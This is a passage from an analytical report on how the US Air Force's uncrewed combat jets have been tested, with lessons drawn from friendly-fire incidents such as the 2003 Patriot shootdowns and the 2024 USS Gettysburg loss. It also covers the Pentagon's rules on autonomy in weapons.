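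| Creech exercise | YFQ-44A operates from a base outside the usual test setting | The same unit generated the sorties | Live uncrewed and crewed aircraft, simulated scenarios |
| First missile firing, July | YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 from under its wing | A human operator kept the decision to fire | Live aircraft and missile, digital target |
| Control from a fighter, October | One YFQ-44A carries out orders from an F-22 | The F-22's pilot gave high-level directives | Live aircraft, simulated combat tasks |
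| Second missile firing, November | YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 from its internal bay | A human operator kept the decision to fire | Live aircraft and missile, digital target |

The exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California was mostly about how to deploy the jets and keep them flying. U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official in charge of buying fighters, as preferring "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" to a perfect one that never arrives. The 85% is a figure of speech, not a measured success rate. Accepting an imperfect system is reasonable for maintenance or search patterns, where crews can work around a shortcoming, but it would be a poor approach to identifying targets, where the system might mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones.

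The later exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada lasted several days and brought crewed aircraft into the same airspace. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which judges whether equipment works for ordinary units, observed it under a faster testing process. Its commander told reporters that teams could use such exercises to collect data for decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk. Testers should therefore find practical problems earlier. But the unit running an exercise chooses what to practise, and observers may not be able to repeat a case that went wrong.

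Both types of jet flew beside crewed fighters during the summer, but the fighters' crews did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Anduril had by then tested the controls in two kinds of simulation. One ran the software against a simulated aircraft and its surroundings, and the other added some of the real hardware, which can expose timing faults that a software-only test would miss.

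The October flight then tested this control in the air. The F-22's pilot gave the YFQ-44A directives, including some for simulated combat tasks, and its software determined how to carry them out. This directly tested the link between a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft, which none of the X-62A dogfights had done. But it used only one uncrewed jet, and the Air Force has based its plans on two for each fighter. With two, the pilot has more to track, and the jets have to avoid choosing the same task. According to Stassis, the Air Force planned to use the data for software integration and further development, which suggests it regarded the flight as an early step.

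In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Of these tests, this one comes closest to the problem of systems reacting to each other. A formation flight can reveal overcorrection that makes two well-behaved jets swing further and further apart. How much the test shows about combat depends on the opponents. The positions of digital opponents can be known perfectly. With live opponents, the jets would have to form shared tracks from their own sensors, and uncooperative opponents would try to confuse the jets.

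The largest test began on 3 December, when two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Creech for Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that focuses on networks and command systems. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the trip at about 1,785 miles. The jets can't refuel in the air, so the trip also tested their range.

Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the experimental unit said in September that the exercise would include the first live demonstration of a complete chain of steps with these aircraft, and their first use alongside several kinds of crewed fighter in an attack on enemy air forces. Bartlett expected this part to be small and wanted to learn basics such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked. As of 5 December there were no results. The US Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would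 give "limited details" afterwards and would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes in advance.

### Missiles with and without a real target

In both American firings the missile flew towards a digital target, a set of computed positions in empty airspace, which is a sensible way to begin. Before firing, the Air Force flew the jets with inert weapons to check their handling, then checked the data link between aircraft and missile. The July shot showed that the missile could leave the YFQ-44A safely after an operator's command, and the November shot added the more complicated release from an internal bay. Every simulation needs to be validated, and General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said that the July firing also let engineers check their digital models against real data.

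An AIM-120 normally uses its own small radar to find the target in the last part of its flight. The target was digital, so that radar had nothing to find. Computers can estimate how close the missile would have come to the target, but only by modeling both.

Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that Turkey and Australia had fired missiles from similar uncrewed aircraft before the YFQ-42A did. Late in 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma used its own radar to find a jet-powered target drone and shot it down with a radar-guided missile. Soon afterwards, Australia's Boeing-made MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile.

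The Australian test was closer to a kill web, because tracking, authorisation and firing were split among three aircraft. A crewed Super Hornet tracked the target drone and shared the data, and the crew of an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, authorised the MQ-28 to fire. The test would have failed if the target drone had survived.

Even so, one hit is very little evidence about how often the arrangement would work, because a single attempt can succeed even if the true chance of success is only 5%. In both countries' tests, the targets were drones that the organisers had sent up in airspace they controlled, so the aircraft did not have to distinguish an enemy from an airliner.

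The MQ-28 has since flown in Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific, with the US Air Force's experimental unit taking part. *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise* (Novelly, 2026) quotes a Boeing executive calling this an important "first step". The MQ-28, which is not part of the American programme, flew in the exercise several months before the American jets went to Emerald Flag.

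### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. The service promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. White then says the tests show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

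Both can be true if deciding to attack and carrying out the attack are different things. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on track 12. The software then turns the jet to a good firing position, passes the target's position to the missile, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way, opens the bay doors and releases the missile. Crewed fighters already work partly like this, since a pilot who presses the trigger doesn't operate the doors.

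How much the pilot has decided depends on the parameters. The instructions in this table are invented.

| The pilot's instruction | What the software still decides |
|---|---|
| Attack track 12 within the next 30 seconds | The exact moment and position from which to fire |
| Attack track 12 and anything flying with it | Which aircraft count as flying with it |
| Attack any aircraft labelled hostile in this area for the next ten minutes | Which aircraft to attack, when, and whether to attack at all |

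The first instruction easily fits both statements. The third also sets limits before the jet fires, so an official could perhaps describe it as a human decision. But the software would choose the target, and the pilot might never see it. The promise that aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously seems to rule this out. The U.S. Air Force could make this clearer by specifying that a person must approve each target.

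The service also promises that the operator keeps command of the jet "at all times", but a radio link can't guarantee that under jamming. The July firing does not show what the software would do if the link failed, because the link was working during the attack on the digital target.

### Demonstrations and tests that could have failed

The F-22 flight was a demonstration, which shows that something can happen at least once. It was valuable because nobody had controlled one of these jets from a fighter before. In a test, in the stricter sense, testers decide beforehand what result would count as failure and report every attempt. The flight would have been a test of reliability if the Air Force had first announced that the jet must carry out, say, 95 of 100 orders correctly, then published the count.

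The difference is partly one of publicity, because the public usually learns of a flight after it has gone well. Engineers at Edwards may well have set strict pass criteria for every flight, and a jet that failed to release its missile would have failed by any standard. But if the organisers repeat a difficult manoeuvre until it works and announce only the last attempt, a system that succeeds one time in five can look much like one that always succeeds.

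The announcements of the CCA tests leave out most of the figures that would help an outsider judge reliability:

- How many times each task was tried, and how many attempts failed or ended early.
- How often a person had to correct the software or take over.
- How performance changed when engineers jammed or delayed the radio links.
- How often the shared picture contained a false or duplicate track, and how old its data was.
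- Whether the same scenario gave the same result on repeated runs, and after a software update.
- How much better a crewed fighter did with the jets than without them.

Some of these could be measured without an enormous programme. Suppose the formation completes its task 90% of the time with clear links. If jamming cut that to 60%, about 30 runs with jamming and 30 without would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a smaller drop, to 80%, would take about 200 runs of each kind. Simulators can supply many more runs, but enough live flights with jamming are needed to check the simulators against.

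The Air Force has good reasons to keep some of the results secret. An enemy that knew how well an aircraft performed under a particular kind of jamming, for example, could work out which kind to use. The service could still publish less sensitive figures, such as the total number of attempts and interventions in its exercises. Researchers have already published at least this much about a military aircraft, from the X-62A safety tests.

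## What accidents and use in war have shown

Accident reports are the best public evidence of how aircraft, sensors and command posts fail together, though they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Investigators start from a failure and often have recordings, wreckage and witnesses from several units, whereas air forces announce flights that went well.

For example, if IFF equipment failed on 1% of the 40,000 flights in a hypothetical war, it would fail on 400 flights. If an air-defence crew shot down one of those aircraft, investigators would rightly list the failed equipment among the causes. But nobody would investigate the other 399 flights, which landed safely, and without data on those flights, investigators could not tell how dangerous such a failure is.

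The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets have not yet fought in a war, so most of the evidence comes from older air-defence networks. These also combine sensors, shared tracks, radio links and rules of engagement, and they have failed in some of the ways that a formation of uncrewed jets could fail.

### The British Tornado

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its software classifies the object, and the system can launch a missile within about a minute. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members.

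The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

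The board listed eight contributory factors. One was the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Another factor was that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

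The identification equipment failed at both ends. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any IFF query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that was not shown in the cockpit.

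The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but having them might not have saved this aircraft. Mode 1 uses the same transponder as the other identification code, so the two are not independent ways of recognising an aircraft. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would have stopped Mode 1 as well.

The battery was also poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The board thought the poor connection might also explain the missing codes, in which case the late equipment weakened two safeguards that seem independent.

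There was a procedure for aircraft whose identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, but aircrews could use it only if they knew about the failure. The planners who wrote the rules for returning aircraft had also not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published accounts disagree on an important point.

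The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the findings of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

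John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led a later US Army study of the Patriot losses, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that electromagnetic interference in the radar, not the F/A-18, produced the false missile track. The Patriot's newer missile carries its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

Better classification or IFF might have prevented the loss if CENTCOM was right that the Patriot system misclassified a real aircraft. If Hawley was right, the operators were querying an object that didn't exist, so even a valid reply from the F/A-18's transponder might not have helped. In either case, the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report added little or no evidence, much like the copied radar report that shrinks a track's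 stated error.

Hawley also describes how the missiles came to be launched. A Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby.

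When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Because of the new precaution, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot. The launcher did exactly what its designers intended, so the case illustrates Leveson's view that accidents can happen without any part breaking.

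In a third incident, between the two losses, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the battery had targeted the F-16, which then destroyed the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system, so in this case the error was made in the air. Much less has been published about this incident than about the other two, perhaps because nobody in an aircraft died.

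### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The US Army general responsible for air-defence training considered this rate of friendly fire unacceptable and asked for the study.

The often-quoted 18% is easy to misread as the chance that a friendly aircraft would be hit.

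| Compared with | Friendly aircraft hit | Rate | 95% range if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 2 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 2 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

Both rates describe the same two losses. The first is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly. The ranges are wide because there were only two losses, and they should probably be wider because commanders changed procedures after the first loss.

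The two rates differ so much because real targets were very rare. The Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a system that wrongly attacked only one friendly flight in 10,000 would attack about four friendly aircraft over 41,000 flights, while facing nine enemy missiles.

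The nine missile engagements are also the clearest success in this record. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Automation was hard to avoid because, as the Arms Control Association reported, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the missiles with the shortest flights.

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley pointed out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission first, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

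### Automation bias and other explanations

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People with this bias watch the system less carefully and accept its recommendations without weighing other evidence. Hawley thought years of US Army decisions had made this bias likely among Patriot crews.

Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about the risks of relying on automation in air defence. A senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 losses later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

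Automation bias explains the crews' training better than it explains the decision to fire on the Tornado. The crew that fired had one minute to decide. The system showed a missile symbol, there was no IFF reply, and the crew had no direct link to headquarters. A sceptical crew with the same information might also have fired. To show bias in a particular decision, investigators need evidence that the crew had good reasons to doubt the system and ignored them.

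The investigators of the F/A-18's loss disagreed about this. According to Hawley, an Army board decided that the officer directing the battalion had enough evidence to stop the attack after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. CENTCOM announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The inquiries into the Tornado's loss also weighed its causes differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board looked at all three incidents and stressed poor IFF, the lack of a shared picture and largely automatic operation.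 It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the IFF problem, which had appeared in many training exercises.

McCarthy (2013) applied Leveson's method to the Tornado's loss in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis that Leveson supervised. McCarthy concluded that the battery had depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, and needed another in case that one failed. This conclusion is more useful to a designer than the finding that a transponder broke, because some transponders will always break.

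These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. If the transponder was the main problem, engineers should repair it and add a cockpit warning. If crews trusted the software too much, they need better training and more control over it. The Army changed its training, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications. The general who requested the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that the new training is enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to act.

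### USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, the US Navy lost an aircraft in a similar way, although its ships and aircraft had far better data links. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

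The Truman's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of those missiles. They had several ways to identify the jet, and the Navy's investigation found problems with most of them. The table draws on Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and The Washington Times (2025).

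| Source of information | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults: some replies were old, missing from the display or not matched to the ship's tracks |
| Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | Down for about three hours earlier in the evening, and unreliable for weeks |
| The ship's own radar | Coverage reduced until shortly before the firing, while a helicopter landed |
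| A radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| The air-defence plan | Not fully approved or sent to every unit |
| The people on watch | A new shift did not know about the IFF fault, and observers thought all friendly aircraft had landed |

If six independent sources each failed one night in five, all six would fail on the same night about once in 43 years. The Gettysburg's sources were not independent, because most of them were affected by the same worn equipment, hurried preparation and busy night. They had not all failed completely either, as the investigation found several pieces of information that should have shown the jets were friendly.

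The faults were harmful largely because the crew didn't know about them. If the crew had known that the IFF system was unreliable, they would have learned very little from a missing reply. They believed that both IFF and Link 16 were working, so the "unknown" jets looked more suspicious than they should have. This resembles automation bias, but it could also happen to people who generally distrust machines and don't know that this one is broken.

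The captain of the Gettysburg decided to shoot, whereas the Patriot in automatic mode fires by default. The investigation held the captain responsible for a wrong decision. A person's approval did not prevent the loss, because the captain understood the situation poorly and the crew could not correct that understanding. An F-22 pilot who approves an uncrewed jet's attack based on a shared track could be in the same position.

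The strike group was also slow to react. Its lawyer, an officer elsewhere in the group, noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a fairly quick order could have come too late to protect the second jet.

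The Navy's public explanation focused mostly on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and cohesion across the group. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, even though it was in charge of the group's air defence. The short summary doesn't mention the faults in IFF or Link 16.

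When the Navy released the investigation, one officer told reporters that the problem connecting IFF to the ships' combat system existed "across the board", not only on the Gettysburg. A fault shared by a whole fleet is harder to notice than one on a single ship, because there is no better-performing ship to compare it with. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system's deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives.

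Many of the investigation's conclusions remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave to software and to the crew. But the public record rules out the possibility that one broken part alone caused the loss.

### Friendly fire in 2026

At least four more American aircraft were lost to friendly fire in 2026, but the official statements so far do not explain why.

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, early in the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences but gives no cause, because the investigation had only begun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing unnamed sources, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. *Três F-15E dos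 EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September the Congressional Research Service listed all three as friendly-fire losses.

It matters whether a fighter or a ground battery fired, because a fighter pilot may have been close enough to see the other aircraft, while a battery would have relied on radar and IFF, as in 2003. Until investigators publish their findings, the losses can't be counted as evidence about data links or automation.

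The fourth aircraft, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The case may prove especially relevant to uncrewed jets because one aircraft seems to have misidentified another from its own side, but the preliminary finding is too brief to show how this happened.

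### The crash of the YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, crashed and was destroyed shortly after take-off from its maker's airport in California. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", which had nothing to do with networks.

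An autopilot of this type uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control settings that should produce a given movement. Those settings depend on the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. If either figure is wrong, the aircraft will respond too strongly or too weakly. The company has not published the size of the error or how it arose.

This was a fault in the flight autonomy of a single aircraft. Nothing in the published findings involves a data link, a shared track, mission software or another aircraft, so the crash is not evidence that the network failed or that it works.

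The YFQ-42A mishap illustrates that an old safety record can be weak evidence that new software is safe. The president of General Atomics said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties. But that autopilot flies drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A has a new one, designed for a fighter's sharp turns, which had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a fault would have supported 95% confidence only that the new autopilot failed on fewer than about 7% of flights.

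General Atomics and the Air Force jointly investigated, changed the software and resumed flying after about six weeks. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* quotes Colonel Helfrich, who buys the Air Force's fighters, as saying that the response justified accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. His argument is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody on board, provided that the airspace and ground below are clear. A fault like this would be far worse if it first appeared in a fleet of several hundred jets with the same autopilot.

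Buying two designs also helped, because Anduril's YFQ-44A was not grounded and the Air Force's experimental unit flew it in an exercise the same week. If both jets had used the same flight software, the service might have had to ground both.

### Drones and shared data in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided much more experience of software guiding weapons in combat, though mostly on small drones that attack ground targets. These drones use software guidance mainly because of jamming. A pilot usually steers such a drone by watching video from its camera, and often loses the signal in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. With onboard guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it.

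Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach and hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the lower rates, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at the higher rates fewer than two. These figures are estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and units may use drones with autonomous navigation against different targets or in easier conditions. A fair comparison would send drones with and without the software against similar targets under the same jamming.

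Official claims and outside estimates of a drone attack's results can differ widely. In its best-known drone attack, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones, each with its own operator, from trucks hidden near Russian air bases. Its security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and around 10 destroyed. The security service also said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, but neither count shows how many hits depended on the software.

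Ukraine also shares data widely through its Delta system, which collects reports from drones, satellites, sensors and observers on a digital map that units across the armed forces can use. Delta is probably the closest wartime equivalent to the shared picture that American planners want, and it has kept working through years of war against an enemy that jams signals and attacks computer networks. People decide which targets on the map to attack and which weapons to use.

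That is good evidence that a shared picture can be useful in a major war, but weaker evidence about a formation of jets. A tank on Delta's map may stay in place for several minutes while people check it, but an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in one minute. The numbers of targets found or destroyed that officials announce also don't show how many entries on the map were duplicates or mistakes.

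### Maven in operations

Project Maven is the best-documented American case of AI helping to choose targets in combat. In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore said a person checked the result of every step that used AI.

Central Command had also tried software that recommended which weapon to use and in what order to attack, and found that it often did worse than people. Official accounts are rarely this frank, which makes the finding more believable than most praise of the system. It also suggests that software useful for one task, such as drawing attention to a possible rocket launcher, can still be poor at another, such as planning how to attack it.

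None of this shows how accurate the strikes were. To measure Maven's effect, investigators would need to know how many of its suggestions people rejected, how many of the accepted ones were wrong, and how many targets people would have found without it. If people accept 99% of the suggestions, either the software is very good or they are barely checking it, and investigators could only find out which by examining the targets independently.

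Speed makes that examination harder. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, as an assessment mentioned earlier found, each handles about 100 times as many targets. That leaves far less human attention for each target unless commanders use some of the saved time for checking.

### Why successes and near misses go uncounted

Accident reports make networks look worse than they are because they leave out the accidents that networks prevent. When IFF correctly identifies a friendly aircraft, or a data link stops a crew from firing on one, nothing visible happens and nobody writes a report. By contrast, the Patriot's interceptions were recorded because they involved explosions, and the F-16's ground-collision system gets credit for its rescues because it visibly takes over the aircraft.

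Near misses are also undercounted, which makes networks look better than they are. A pilot may never learn that a missile crew almost attacked. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 that night without firing at it, and the public learned of this only because investigators were examining the two jets the crew did fire at. In 2003, Patriots nearly shot down another F/A-18, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), but no published inquiry reconstructs that case in as much detail as the Tornado case.

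People may also keep quiet because a report could lead to punishment or embarrassment, or because describing a weakness could help an enemy. After the Gettysburg incident, accounts by one of the pilots reached social media. The investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another such incident.

Overlooking near misses can do lasting harm. Hawley recalled anecdotal reports that Patriots had come close to attacking friendly aircraft in the 1991 war. The Army remembered the interceptions instead and came to trust the automatic mode more. If it had counted and investigated the near misses, it might have learned about the classification problem 12 years before anyone died from it.

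The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that, after every take-off, a controller send the aircraft an IFF interrogation and confirm that it replied. The main purpose was to catch a failed transponder before the aircraft came near a missile battery. If controllers also recorded the results, they would have a far better measure of reliability than two wrecked aircraft can provide. With a true failure rate of 1%, they would find about 410 failures in 41,000 flights, give or take 40.

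## Whether official testing is keeping up

American weapons go through two main kinds of official test. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, government testers judge whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, normally before full-rate production. The military services run these tests. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the operational ones and by law must approve the test plans of major programmes.

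Much of the public evidence on how well official testing works comes from auditors and expert panels, who read policies, visit test centres and interview officials. They can find that a rule is missing or that programmes ignore an existing one. But they don't fly the aircraft, so they can't measure how often a shared track is wrong.

### What the rules require before fielding

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Pentagon has deliberately left vague. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings against an adaptive enemy, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures.

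The directive has three categories of weapon, shown here with invented examples of an uncrewed jet.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | The pilot approves an attack on track 12 |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | The jet picks one of several hostile tracks, and the pilot can call it off |
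| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further action by an operator | The jet attacks any hostile track in an area after losing its radio link |

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and so are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

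The US Air Force promises that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. If the jets have no mode that releases a weapon without that decision, they are probably semi-autonomous and would need testing but not the senior review.

A weapon's category can depend on how commanders use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. These can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in the field an operator has had to approve each attack. Commanders could therefore change how autonomous such a weapon is in practice without changing its software.

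The phrase "specific group" is also ambiguous. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have since split up to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one. Enemy fighters can scatter in seconds, so the same question would come up much more often in air combat.

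### When the software or the network changes

Engineers who change a weapon after its first operational test must test it again to check that its critical safety features still work. They must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software to see whether the change broke anything. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, that state needs further testing too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that changes resulting from machine learning also require retesting.

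These rules are reasonably strict for a single weapon, but they fit a network less well. Suppose the five-member formation has passed its tests, and then the owners of the ground radar change how the radar labels aircraft. The jets' software has not changed, so their programme office may see no reason to test them again. But a rule that was safe with the old labels may not be safe with the new ones. A tester could reasonably argue that the radar is part of the weapon system, and the radar's owners could reasonably disagree.

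Just Security expects networks of connected platforms to challenge definitions that focus on the individual weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring the radar, data links and fusion software into the review. It would be hard to define what reviewers were approving, because even the five-member formation had 24 possible routes from detection to attack. Reviewers could approve a set of permitted combinations and the conditions each member must meet, but somebody would need the authority to keep an ally's radar within those conditions.

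In 2021 NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which is reliability. Under that principle, each application should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. This covers later changes more clearly than a single approval before fielding does. But the principles give much less detail than the American directive on who must approve what. Also, a network built to be recombined during a battle does not have one well-defined use.

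### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), aims to speed up the military's use of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents. It also calls for rigorous testing and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The revised directive could therefore make the testing rules either stricter or looser.

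Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, worried that the new version would loosen the rules, and asked the defense secretary in a letter what safeguards would apply if it shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. The 90 days ended on 3 September. There seem to have been no public reports of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing weapon review, now Pentagon policy, a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require autonomous systems to let operators supervise them, step in and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures,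 unintended behaviour and near misses.

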